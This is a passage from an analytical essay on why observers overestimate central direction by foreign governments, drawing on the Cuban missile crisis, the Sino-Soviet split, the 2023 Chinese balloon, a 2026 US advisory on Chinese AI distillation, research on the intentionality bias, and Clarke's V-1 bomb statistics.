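| Intensive inspection | 1 | −1 |
| Casual inspection | −1 | 2 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side always wants to switch once it knows what the other is doing. Suppose the Soviets install missiles with probability *p*. Intensive inspection is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 to the Americans, and casual inspection is worth −*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 3*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 3/5. The Americans would always inspect intensively if *p* were higher and casually if it were lower. So a single, fully rational Soviet leader does best by installing missiles at random with probability 3/5.

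An observer watching such a leader over several rounds would see him install missiles in some and hold back in others, and might conclude that hawks and doves were taking turns in charge of the Kremlin. Bundy made a similar mistake about Khrushchev's two letters. Inconsistent behaviour is therefore poor evidence of either a divided government or a cunning one.

The historian Barton Bernstein reviewed the 1999 revised edition of *Essence of Decision*, which Allison wrote with Philip Zelikow, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2000). He granted that the book had been influential, but concluded that the new edition did not explain the crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

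Allison's work remains useful, though not as a set of three theories. Bendor and Hammond still thought it essential to compare explanations that assume one actor with explanations that assume many, and Allison's questions about routines and bargaining are good ones to ask before inferring a purpose from a detail. But Bendor and Hammond also warned that his analysis gives readers no good grounds for believing that unitary models fail in the Cuban case, because the version he tested was so weak.

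### The communist bloc

Observers can also mistake several governments for one. In May 1951 Dean Rusk, then the State Department official responsible for East Asia, suggested in a speech that the new communist government in Beijing might be "a Slavic Manchukuo on a larger scale". Manchukuo was the puppet state Japan had set up in Manchuria.

At the time it was reasonable to believe that Moscow and Beijing were working together. Mao Zedong had signed an alliance with Stalin in February 1950. Stalin had approved North Korea's invasion of the South, on condition that Mao agreed, and Chinese troops were fighting Americans in Korea as Rusk spoke. The two governments were coordinating, and Stalin's veto over the invasion came close to central direction. But Stalin did not control Mao, who had won a civil war with his own army, sometimes against Stalin's advice. The Americans also knew that a communist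 government could leave the bloc, because Yugoslavia's had broken with Moscow in 1948.

The Sino-Soviet alliance began to fail in the late 1950s. Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956 without consulting Mao. In 1959 he withdrew a promise to give China a sample atomic bomb, and in 1960 he recalled the Soviet experts working there. By 1963 the two Communist parties were attacking each other openly in print, and in 1969 their countries' soldiers fought on the border.

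Some CIA analysts who read the Soviet and Chinese party press closely argued early on that the Sino-Soviet quarrel was serious, but they had trouble convincing colleagues. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in 1961, claimed that the split was a deception meant to put the West off its guard, and James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, took the idea seriously. The border fighting of 1969 did not change Golitsyn's mind, and he was still defending the claim in a book in 1984.

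Public talk of a "Sino-Soviet bloc" did not always reflect the unitary-actor error. The historian John Lewis Gaddis found that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, privately expected the alliance to break up even as he spoke of a bloc in public. Dulles tried to speed up the split by putting pressure on China, which he thought would force Mao to ask Moscow for more than it would give.

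Private beliefs and the decisions based on them are better evidence of the error than speeches. Robert McNamara wrote in his 1995 memoir that he and his colleagues had misjudged the war in Vietnam because they saw Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, as a communist first and a nationalist second. He was writing with hindsight, but the 1979 war between China and Vietnam, four years after the communists won, supports his view.

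### One ministry taken for the government

A sincere official who speaks for only part of a government may also mislead an observer. Jervis's Hypothesis 10 is that a state learns about another state's policies mostly from its foreign ministry, and so tends to take the ministry's position for that of the whole government. Jervis allows that this is often accurate, but it goes wrong when the government is divided or the ministry is acting without authority.

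His main example is from 1918, when Britain and France wanted Japan to send troops into Siberia during the Russian civil war. Their ambassadors dealt mostly with the foreign minister, Motono, who was willing to go ahead without American consent. The Allied governments concluded that Japan was preparing to do so, but Motono was in a minority. The main Japanese force landed only in August, after President Wilson had proposed a joint expedition.

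Motono did hold the view that the ambassadors reported, but they mistook it for the view of the whole government. Jervis suspected that America's NATO allies had made the same mistake over the proposed multilateral force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several countries. The allies dealt mostly with the American officials who favoured the scheme, and so may have overrated Washington's commitment to it.

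In these cases the foreign ministry, or the officials nearest to it, were keener than the rest of the government. In Nazi Germany the diplomats were less keen. Foreign governments that asked them about Hitler's plans were often misled, because the diplomats generally did not know about the plans or did not like them. Germany and Japan also sometimes deliberately misinformed their own ambassadors, who could then deceive other governments more convincingly. An observer who correctly judged a German ambassador to be sincere and moderate would have learned very little about Hitler.

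The domestic cases in Jervis's footnotes are less convincing tests. In the House of Representatives, each party thought the other more disciplined, but a Democrat could get this comparison wrong by underrating his own party's discipline while judging the Republicans correctly. He has sat through his own party's quarrels, and may remember them better than the many votes on which his colleagues voted together. Voting records could help settle this. The claim about labour disputes, that each side may wrongly think the other's headquarters is in control, avoids this problem because it makes no comparison. That mistake could also hinder negotiations, since a negotiator who believes the people across the table are only following orders has little reason to bargain with them.

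### The balloon of 2023

In late January 2023 a Chinese balloon carrying surveillance equipment drifted over Alaska and Canada and then across the United States. After people in Montana spotted it, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing, and on 4 February an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina. The Chinese foreign ministry said it was a civilian research airship blown off course by the wind. The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to condemn the Chinese Communist Party for a "brazen violation" of American sovereignty.

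Later statements by American officials supported parts of both accounts. President Biden said in June that he did not think China's leadership had known where the balloon was or what was in it, and that the episode had been "more embarrassing than it was intentional". A few days later he told donors that the wind had blown it off course and that Xi Jinping, China's leader, had been upset because he had not known about it. The Pentagon said that month that it did not believe the balloon had collected intelligence while crossing the country. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also thought the wind was a likely explanation, because the balloon's motor was too weak to overcome it.

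If this is right, the balloon resembles the stray U-2 of 1962. Somebody in the Chinese state ordered a surveillance programme and launched the balloon, but nobody ordered it to fly across Montana. The House was right to call it a Chinese spy balloon, but probably wrong to call the flight "brazen" if that meant Beijing had sent it over the United States on purpose.

Biden's account is not conclusive. He had a reason to offer Xi an excuse, because Blinken was then making the visit he had postponed, and the government did not publish the intelligence behind the account. Beijing did not welcome the excuse. Biden had called Xi a dictator in the same remarks to donors, and the foreign ministry protested angrily. Xi could hardly have confirmed the story without admitting that part of his state was running a spying operation without his knowledge.

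### Six companies and one country

On 8 September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but accuse these companies of breaking American companies' terms of use by going through proxy services and shared subscriptions.

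The agencies describe the companies in great detail but say little about the Chinese government. In the summary, they describe the companies as acting "likely with Chinese government awareness", and in the section on attribution they use the phrase "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". Neither phrase alleges that Beijing gave an order. The agencies do come close to treating the companies as one actor when they write that "the China-based AI sector" has turned to a distillation strategy, since competitors do not ordinarily share a strategy.

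Journalists attributed more to China as a whole than officials had. Defense One (2026) began its report with China trying to obtain the secrets of American models, and named the companies only afterwards. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* said the agencies had found distillation to be a critical part of "China's AI industrial policy", but the agencies had called it the core of the companies' own model development. CyberScoop also said that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it. Similarly, in April, a White House memo quoted by Lawfare blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China", and Axios ran the headline *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Headline writers may write "China" only because it is short, but people who read only the headlines will think that China was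 responsible.

The Chinese commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against the companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The foreign ministry separately dismissed the advisory as smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). In an earlier statement about Moonshot, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the commerce ministry both denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that everyone does it.

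Chinese officials were milder in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation. The regulators at the talks may have disagreed with the commerce ministry, or a single government may have been polite in private and fierce in public. An American who heard only one of these messages would be in the same position as the ambassadors who talked to Motono.

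Liu Wei, a Beijing academic, accused Washington of forcibly linking companies' technical work to the Chinese government and military. The Global Times, a state newspaper, quoted him in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). He has a point, but the same article links American companies to their government in much the same way. Its evidence of American anxiety and protectionism includes the advisory, a remark by the Treasury secretary about beating China, and a report that Anthropic, an American company, had declined to let a British government institute test its latest model. British officials reportedly feared that companies were falling into line with the administration. Yet the administration had recently used export controls to curb foreign access to Anthropic's best models, which does not suggest that the two were coordinating.

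Investigators are often right to attribute many accounts to a single company. Lawfare reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese labs together used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The agencies describe companies spreading their requests over many accounts and providers to avoid detection, which an investigator who treated each account as a separate actor would miss. But after correctly tracing thousands of accounts to a few companies, an investigator may trace the companies to one government, and the public evidence for that second step is much weaker.

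Parts of the Chinese state distil American models for their own purposes, but it does not follow that Moonshot does so on the state's behalf. Some people think the second step hardly matters. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, argues that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". Officials can certainly reach the companies, and have held talks with Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, about restricting foreign access to China's best models, according to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*. Military researchers have also used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

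Six companies could behave alike without a shared plan. American export controls limit the advanced chips they can buy, and distillation lets them get more from the chips they have. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. Any company short of chips would see the same advantage. However, explaining the behaviour by a chip shortage leads to different expectations than explaining it by a shared plan.

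| Evidence | One national plan | Companies with the same incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Companies start soon after an instruction | Each starts when it needs data for a new model |
| Targets | Companies divide up the American models and skills | Companies query the same leading models and duplicate work |
| Data | Companies pool the answers | Each keeps its own |
| Documents | Orders or subsidies tied to distilling American models | General encouragement at most |
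| A company that abstains | Officials press it to join, or have exempted it | It may fall behind, but officials leave it alone |

The public evidence favours incentives, though not decisively. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024, Moonshot's from mid-2025 and those of Alibaba and MiniMax from late 2025. This looks more like companies adopting a useful method one by one than like a response to an order. But these may be the dates when the campaigns were detected, and the advisory isn't always accurate about dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model only at the end of September 2025.

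The agencies say DeepSeek and Moonshot both distilled Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, an overlap that would be wasteful if the companies were working together. The companies do use the same grey market of proxy services, but so might any customer whom American companies refuse to serve. Coordination would be much better supported if answers to identical sets of questions appeared in several companies' training data, but the agencies don't mention this in their account of the individual companies.

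Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. The government documents encouraged distillation, partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but AsiaOne reports that they did not instruct companies to distil American models. Secret instructions could still exist. Because the government publicly encouraged distillation, the agencies' claim that it knew is easy to believe, at least for distillation in general.

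ByteDance is the hardest case to reconcile with a binding national plan. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) reports that the company's founder banned distilling rival models in 2023. The ban caused intense debate inside the company, whose best models have since fallen behind those of smaller rivals. The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* notes that no Chinese technology company has more to lose from American regulators, but argues that a rule made in 2023 cannot have been a response to sanctions that Washington first threatened in 2026. That argument seems hasty, because the American government had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, which already gave ByteDance reason to be careful. Either way, one of China's largest AI developers seems to have avoided distilling rival models for three years for reasons of its own.

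Most of the agencies' recommendations make sense on either explanation. They advise American companies to detect suspicious accounts, alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, and share intelligence with one another. The difference matters more for diplomacy. If Beijing runs the campaigns, it can end them by agreement. If the six companies are competing with one another, Beijing would have to police each of them, and each would be tempted to continue while its rivals stopped. If all six stopped in the same week after an order from Beijing, that would be good evidence that the government can direct them, but not proof that the government told them to start.

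## Why observers see more central direction than there is

Kennedy had one afternoon to interpret Anderson's death, while American officials had more than a decade to assess relations between Moscow and Beijing. One cause probably doesn't explain both mistakes. Psychologists and political scientists have proposed several: people want events to form a coherent story, they cannot see a rival's internal quarrels, they assume acts are intentional, they see groups as single entities, and they work for institutions that reward suspicion or hide disagreement. These causes can easily work together. The evidence for them is uneven, and much of it comes from people who have never had to judge a foreign government.

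### The wish for a coherent story

Heuer compares an intelligence analyst to a historian. A scientist who suspects that one thing causes another can collect many cases and check whether the two vary together. An analyst who wants to know why a government has moved its troops usually has a single case in which many things changed at once. So the analyst picks a leading idea, arranges the reports around it and judges the resulting account by whether it is coherent. The account also suggests how events will turn out, and the analyst uses that as a forecast.

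Accidents fit badly into such a story. According to Heuer, analysts know that outcomes often come from blunders, coincidences and badly executed orders, but the evidence usually emerges only later, in memoirs and archives. An analyst can infer a plan from the events alone but usually needs a witness to establish a blunder. In October 1962, for example, nobody in Washington could have known that General Pliyev was out when the missile crew called headquarters.

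People also expect causes to resemble their effects, so a large event seems to need a large cause. Heuer's example is Lee Harvey Oswald, whom many people find too pathetic a figure to have changed history by killing Kennedy. By the same reasoning, observers would expect the Kremlin, not a deputy who happened to be on duty, to have ordered a shot that might start a nuclear war.

Heuer's evidence that people find order in chance events comes from laboratories and other professions. Six heads in a row look like a pattern, but that sequence is as likely as any other sequence of six coin tosses. Paleobiologists who used random numbers to simulate changes in species over time got patterns much like the ones they had been trying to explain in nature. Research psychologists rarely attributed unexpected results to chance variation in the sample, because they could always think of a more persuasive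 cause. Londoners inferred German intentions from where bombs fell, although the distribution was almost random.

None of these people was analysing a foreign government. Heuer writes only that the bias "presumably" affects analysts, and he explains in his preface that he was translating laboratory findings for them in articles first written between 1978 and 1986. He also thought most analysts were not especially prone to conspiracy theories, despite, or perhaps because of, seeing evidence of more real plots than other people do.

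A more serious doubt is that confusion can also make a good story. Kennedy's remark about the sonofabitch who doesn't get the word is a complete story in one sentence. Bundy's theory that hard-liners had overruled Khrushchev was more dramatic than the truth, which was that Khrushchev had read a newspaper column. The wish for coherence may well lead people to prefer a cause to a coincidence, but a feud or a mutiny is also a cause, so something else has to explain why people so often see a plan.

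### What outsiders cannot see

Jervis's simpler explanation is that officials witness the disputes inside their own government but see only the policies that result from a rival's disputes. They then construct a rational explanation for those policies, even though they know that such an explanation would not fit their own.

Jervis argues that the same lack of familiarity leads officials to overrate their own influence. He cites George Kennan's account of American representatives who protested several of the new Bolshevik government's actions. When the Bolsheviks changed their position, the Americans gave themselves much of the credit. They knew exactly what they had said but very little about what else the Bolsheviks were considering.

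Heuer makes a similar argument about individuals. People remember how they have behaved in many situations, so they explain their own acts by their circumstances, while a stranger who lacks this history explains the same acts by the person's character. He thought this difference in information also applied to governments. But the psychological finding behind his argument is weaker than he supposed. In 2006 Bertram Malle pooled 173 published studies of how people explain their own and others' acts, and found almost no difference on average. The expected difference did appear for negative events, which matter most here.

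Being an outsider is probably not enough to produce the error. *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* (2022) repeated an experiment in which people rated how intentional various behaviours were, some imagining that they did these things themselves and others that someone else did. The two groups gave consistent ratings in samples of 46 and 817 people. This does not contradict Jervis, because everyone had read the same descriptions and nobody had inside knowledge. But it suggests that if outsiders do judge differently, the difference comes from what they know rather than from their position alone.

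If ignorance is the cause, better-informed observers should make the error less often. Some of the history fits, since the CIA analysts who noticed the Sino-Soviet quarrel early were the ones reading the party press closely. But the Allied ambassadors in Tokyo had plenty of contact with Motono, and friendly governments misread each other too. In late 1962 McNamara decided to cancel Skybolt, an expensive missile that kept failing its tests and that Britain was counting on for its nuclear bombers. Many people in London suspected a plan to force Britain to give up nuclear weapons. Some State Department officials would have liked that, but they had not made the decision. Few governments have known each other better than those two, yet the British did not know which Americans had made the decision or why.

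Ignorance also does not fully explain why observers imagine that a rival government is united. A minister who cannot see the arguments in a rival's cabinet will lack details about them, but if he knows that his own cabinet constantly quarrels, he ought to guess that the rival's does too.

### Taking acts as intended

One possible explanation is that adults at first judge every act to be intentional and need further thought to conclude that it was an accident. Rosset (2008) proposed this in *It's no accident*, called it the intentionality bias, and ran three experiments to test for it.

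In Rosset's first study, people read sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which could describe a crime or an accident, and chose between the two readings. The half who had to answer quickly chose the intentional reading significantly more often. In the second, Rosset asked people to describe the acts without reminding them that any could be accidental. They gave more intentional interpretations, even for acts that are usually accidents, such as breaking a vase. In the third, some people judged whether the acts in 12 sentences were intentional, and others judged whether they were pleasant. Those judging intention later remembered more of the unintentional sentences, which Rosset took as a sign that they had needed to think harder about those sentences.

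If Rosset is right, officials are most likely to see intention when they have least time, as in a crisis. But other researchers have had mixed results. Hughes and Sandry (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, found that people under time pressure were no more likely to choose the intentional reading. Participants also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional acts, although Rosset's theory says that judging an act to be unintentional takes more thought. In a thesis, Eisenkoeck (2019) reproduced the effect of time pressure but did not confirm the other predictions of Rosset's theory tested there.

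The wording of a sentence can itself suggest intention, so Moore and Pope used film in an experiment published in 2014. Viewers saw a finger strapped to a key, watched the key go down, and said whether the person had pressed it or a device underneath had pulled the finger. The device had always pulled the finger, but viewers said more often than not that the person had pressed the key. When 323 people later did this task online, they called the movement intentional 61% of the time. Some had to remember one digit or six while they watched. This should have made it harder to think of an accident, but it made no reliable difference.

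Tidoni, Merritt and colleagues (2025), in *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited*, noticed that the 2014 experiment had used only one clip. They filmed new ones, some with the finger bent, as if to press, and some with it straight, and analysed the answers of 41 people. In the first half of the session, people called 72% of the bent-finger movements intentional but only 25% of the straight-finger ones. In the second half, the figures were 63% and 29%. If the two postures count equally, people answered "intentional" slightly less than 50% of the time in both halves, which shows no overall bias towards seeing intention. People were also quicker to answer "intentional" for the bent finger and "unintentional" for the straight one. If "intentional" were the default answer, it should have been quicker for both. Tidoni and colleagues concluded that people judge by whether a posture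 suits the goal rather than automatically assuming intention.

Whether 61% is too high is also debatable. People who press keys nearly always mean to, so someone with nothing else to go on could sensibly guess "intentional" every time. The viewers had heard that both kinds of movement would occur, but not how often. Preferring one answer is an error only if the other is correct often enough, and an experiment in which every movement was unintentional provides little evidence of how often movements are unintentional outside the laboratory.

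*Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* (Monroe, Reeder and James, 2015) offers a way to reconcile some of these results. Its five studies compared simple, concrete behaviours with more abstract descriptions of what a person was doing. People judged the concrete behaviours intentional whatever they learned about the person's state of mind, but with the abstract descriptions they considered context and what the person knew or wanted. In a confrontation between states, "the crew fired a missile" is a concrete description and "Moscow has raised the stakes" is an abstract one. If officials reason like the people in these studies, they should be open to evidence about the second claim even when they are rightly sure of the first. The ExComm had hardly any such evidence, and its members moved from the first claim to the second within minutes.

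Some people see intention more readily than others. *Intention Seekers* (Brotherton and French, 2015) found that people who inferred intention in ambiguous events also tended to believe conspiracy theories. This correlation doesn't establish that the habit produces the belief, but it suggests that a government's reading of an incident may depend on who assesses it.

Even a strong intentionality bias would explain only part of the unitary-actor error. It could lead an observer to think that a lost pilot had crossed the border on purpose, but it would not lead the observer to think that the government had ordered an officer to fire when he had fired against orders.

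### Perceiving a group as a single thing

The psychologist Donald Campbell coined the word *entitativity* in 1958 for the degree to which a collection of people is a real entity. He took his criteria from research on how people visually group dots and lines. People look like a unit if they are close together, resemble one another or share a common fate, for instance by moving together in the same direction.

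Campbell's cues are useful, since a marching regiment is more of a unit than a queue at a bus stop. But they can also appear without coordination, as when two allies go on alert after the same warning. An observer who relies on these cues will tend to mistake correlated behaviour for a joint plan, especially when the observer can't see the shared cause.

*The perception of the other in international relations* (Castano, Sacchi and Gries, 2003) reports two experiments on how entitativity, the degree to which a group seems to be a single entity, affects people's judgments of another power. The participants were Americans, some of whom regarded the European Union as an ally and some as more of an enemy. The researchers made the EU seem more or less unified, using a different method in each experiment, and asked how harmful its actions were. Entitativity strengthened the link between participants'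 image of the EU and how harmful they judged its actions to be. A more unified EU seemed more threatening only to those who already thought of it as an enemy.

So perceived unity makes people more confident in applying the opinion they already have of a foreign power, but does not by itself make that power alarming. This confidence is reasonable if the opinion is correct. An American who distrusts the EU may also be right to worry more about a united EU, because it could do more damage. Castano and colleagues measured how harmful the actions seemed, not whether people thought Brussels had planned them. To test the unitary-actor error directly, an experimenter would have to vary how unified a rival looks and then ask participants who ordered a particular border incident.

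People can see their own country this way too. Sacchi, Castano and Brauer (2009), in *Perceiving one's nation*, surveyed Americans and Italians and found that those who saw their nation as more of an entity also attributed more intentionality to it and felt that it kept them safer. In a third study, a role-play about a fictitious situation, making the participants' own group seem more of an entity led them to feel safer and less threatened by the other group.

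This complicates Jervis's contrast between the confusion visible inside one's own government and the apparent order of foreign ones. Ministers see that confusion firsthand, but most citizens don't, and they may find it comforting to think their government knows what it is doing. The public could therefore overestimate the unity of both sides, while its leaders overestimate only the rival's.

### Suspicious agencies and united fronts

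The way governments work may cause some of the error. Jervis points out that certain parts of a bureaucracy feel a duty to be suspicious of every other state, and that officials think they are "playing it safe" when they assume the worst in a doubtful case. He was discussing hostility, but the same reasoning applies to central direction.

Let *p* be the probability that a rival's leaders ordered an act, *M* the harm from failing to react if they did, and *F* the harm from reacting if they did not. On this simple account, reacting is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If missing an order would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, an agency should react whenever the probability is above 10%. If it reacts to ten incidents, each with a 20% chance of having been ordered, it should expect about eight of them to be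 false alarms, even though reacting was the right decision each time.

Assuming central direction as a precaution causes problems when officials forget that it was only a precaution. If an agency writes that it is treating an incident as ordered, later readers of the file can easily mistake this for a finding. The agency may also give too little weight to the harm of a false alarm, which can set off a spiral of hostility. Agencies are rarely blamed for helping to start such a spiral, but people remember when they fail to predict an attack.

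Training may also affect what observers see. Jervis cites an experiment in which Hans Toch and Richard Schulte showed ambiguous pictures to police students. The advanced students saw violence in them more often than the beginners did, presumably because they had come to think of violence as ordinary. Jervis adds that nobody can say which group saw the pictures more accurately. Intelligence officers may likewise see more plots either because they have become suspicious or because they have learned what plots look like.

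Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) provides more direct evidence that an observer's job affects what he notices. She examined over 30,000 documents on how Britain assessed Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations assessed the Soviet Union. Intelligence organizations tended to judge a rival's intentions by its military inventory, since much of their work was collecting and analysing such information. Political leaders gave more weight to vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other side's leaders.

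Judging a country by its missile count or by meetings with its leader could lead to the unitary-actor error, although Yarhi-Milo did not set out to test this. A missile count does not show the arguments over whether to build the missiles. A president who has spent two days with a foreign leader may start to think of the country as that one person, and then be surprised when its army does something the leader never mentioned.

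Institutions also affect what a rival shows the world. Jervis remarks in a footnote that political leaders may have to voice fewer doubts than they have. British cabinet ministers, for example, must by convention either defend in public the decisions they opposed in private or resign. A government trying to deter an attack has even more reason to look united. Khrushchev had this reason to keep quiet about the crew that shot down Anderson. Outsiders who believe such a display are not necessarily reasoning badly, since the other government has tried to mislead them.

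But institutions sometimes encourage observers to see division instead. Negotiators like to claim that hard-liners at home limit what they can concede. During the Cold War, some Western specialists made careers out of detecting factions in the Kremlin, sometimes from little more than who stood next to whom at a parade. An agency with a department for studying a rival's internal politics employs at least some people to find disagreement.

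### How well established the general claim is

Jervis called his statements hypotheses, and his caution is still appropriate. He criticized other scholars for forgetting that states are not individuals and that psychological findings apply to organizations only "with great care". He also warned against calling every wrong judgement a distortion. Evidence about a rival's intentions is usually so ambiguous that those who turn out to be wrong may have had as much support for their view as those who turn out to be right. He thought Churchill and Chamberlain handled evidence about Hitler in much the same way, each fitting events into what he already believed.

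A single mistake therefore cannot show that people are biased. Kennedy's inference about the Soviet orders was mistaken but plausible. Establishing a general bias requires many judgements that err more in one direction than the other.

Historical cases cannot show whether observers overestimate central direction more often than they underestimate it, because of how scholars choose the cases. Suppose leaders ordered 50 of 100 border incidents, and observers mistook ten of the unauthorized acts for ordered ones and ten of the ordered acts for unauthorized ones. The observers would have no overall bias. But if the first kind of mistake led to confrontations and the second mostly to missed warnings that nobody wrote about, historians would collect ten examples of the unitary-actor error and few of its opposite. The real imbalance is probably less extreme, since a missed warning can end in a surprise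 attack. Historians also need a record of the mistake, and they have one of Bundy's mistake about Khrushchev's letters only because Kennedy was taping the meeting.

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem, but their participants and tasks differ from those in real policymaking. Individuals may also make mistakes that a group of advisers would catch. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested this in three large experiments on biases that could make foreign policy more aggressive, including the intentionality bias. Groups were about as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, so discussion does not reliably correct these biases. The result may not hold in governments, though, because unlike groups that meet for one experiment, they have rival departments, files going back twenty years, and officials whose careers depend on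 the answer.

Outsiders almost certainly see less of a government's quarrels than insiders do, and governments almost certainly try to look more united than they are. Both would tend to make observers overestimate unity. The role of psychological habits is less certain. The intentionality bias in particular now looks more like judgements that depend on the situation than an automatic reflex. Nobody has established how often officials overestimate central direction, or by how much.

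A fair test would start with a list of incidents compiled by someone who didn't know how observers had interpreted them, such as every recorded airspace violation between two countries over twenty years. The list would have to include incidents that leaders did order, because an observer who attributes everything to the leadership will be right about those. For each incident, researchers would compare what the other government believed at the time, ideally expressed as a probability, with what the archives later revealed. They would need to assess intention, authority, the plan and the decision-maker separately.

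Suppose leaders ordered 60 of 200 incidents, or 30%. If observers had on average put the probability of an order at 50%, they would have overestimated it by 20 percentage points. If their average had been 30%, they would have had no general bias, even if they were badly wrong about particular incidents. Researchers would also have to record beliefs and precautions separately, because a government may sensibly go on alert over something it thinks was probably an accident.

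Yarhi-Milo traced what officials believed through thousands of documents, which suggests that the first half of such a study is feasible. She did not try to judge whether they were right, because that would have meant establishing what the leaders of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union intended. Finding out whether someone ordered a particular flight should be easier. But the archives would have to be open on both sides, and a government that punished nobody for an unauthorized act may have left no record that it was unauthorized.

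Experiments could help separate the causes. Researchers could give working intelligence analysts disguised files on real incidents, half of them ordered by the country's leaders and half not, and tell some analysts that the country was a rival and others that it was an ally or their own. If Jervis is right about unequal information, adding accounts of the country's internal quarrels should reduce the error. If suspicion is the problem, the label "rival" should increase the error even when the files are otherwise identical.

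## How much a run of incidents proves, and the opposite mistake

People usually infer a plan from several incidents close together, and rarely from just one. They decide that so many cannot be a coincidence. Sometimes they are right, but coincidences are more common than most people expect, and they become even more common during a crisis.

### Flying bombs on south London

In June 1944 Germany began attacking London with V-1 "flying bombs", small pilotless aircraft packed with explosive. More than 2,300 of them fell on the city and killed an estimated 5,500 people, according to the Royal Statistical Society's magazine *Significance* (2019). Londoners noticed that the bombs seemed to fall in clusters, as if the Germans were aiming at some districts and sparing others.

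R. D. Clarke, an actuary at the Prudential insurance company, checked this in *An Application of the Poisson Distribution* (1946). He divided 144 square kilometres of south London into 576 equal squares and counted the hits on each. The area had received 537 bombs, an average of 0.932 per square. He compared his counts with the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the average is *λ*, the probability of exactly *k* events is *e*^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!. For a square with no hits, this is *e*^(−0.932), or about 0.394, so chance alone should leave about 227 of the 576 squares untouched.

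| Bombs on a square | Squares expected by chance | Squares observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 226.7 | 229 |
| 1 | 211.4 | 211 |
| 2 | 98.5 | 93 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 35 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 7 |
| 5 or more | 1.6 | 1 |

If the bombs had clustered, Clarke would have found too many squares with no hits or many hits, and too few in between. Instead, the two columns are very close. When bombs fall at random, a mismatch at least as large as the one he found occurs 88% of the time. The mathematician William Feller later used the table in a textbook to illustrate that "to the untrained eye randomness appears as regularity or tendency to cluster".

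Chance produces clusters because where each bomb lands doesn't depend on where the earlier ones fell. After only 29 random bombs, it is more likely than not that two have hit the same square, even though at least 547 of the 576 squares are still untouched. To spread 537 bombs evenly, the Germans would have had to steer each new one away from the squares they had already hit, so a perfectly even pattern would have been much better evidence of design than clusters.

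One square did get hit unusually often. The other rows of the table account for 530 of the 537 bombs, so the one square in the bottom row must have received seven. If the bombs fell at random, some square in the area would receive seven or more only about 3% of the time. That is mildly surprising, but anyone who searches a map for its strangest feature will often find something about as unlikely.

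Shaw and Shaw (2019) repeated the exercise with modern map data in *The flying bomb and the actuary*. They did not know exactly which area Clarke had used, so they chose a similar one with 532 hits, and the counts again fitted the Poisson distribution closely. They also found that fewer bombs had fallen on north London.

That difference matters because Clarke had deliberately chosen an area where the average density hardly varied, whereas over the whole city it varied a great deal. Evans and Delaney, in *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, mapped 2,420 hits and found that the density fell with distance from Tower Bridge, which they took as the aiming point. The City of London, right beside the bridge, received 6.6 bombs per square kilometre, while the average for the London region was 1.3. So the Germans did plan to hit London, but their weapon was too inaccurate to pick out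 a neighbourhood. A Lambeth resident would have been right to think the Germans were attacking London, but almost certainly wrong to think they were after her street in particular. An observer who asks whether incidents reveal a plan therefore has to specify the plan first and work out what pattern of incidents it would produce.

### Three incidents in one day

Suppose officials in country A watch their border with country B. They think there is a 10% chance that B's leaders are carrying out a plan of provocation. Such a plan would have a 30% chance of producing three or more incidents in a day. If there is no plan, the incidents are stray acts, and the number per day follows a Poisson distribution. There have been three incidents today.

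Bayes' theorem tells the officials how far to change their minds. The probability of a plan, given the incidents, is

The probability that there is a plan, given the incidents, is (prior × chance of the incidents if there is a plan) ÷ (the same product + (1 − prior) × chance of the incidents if there is no plan), where the prior is the probability of a plan before taking the incidents into account.

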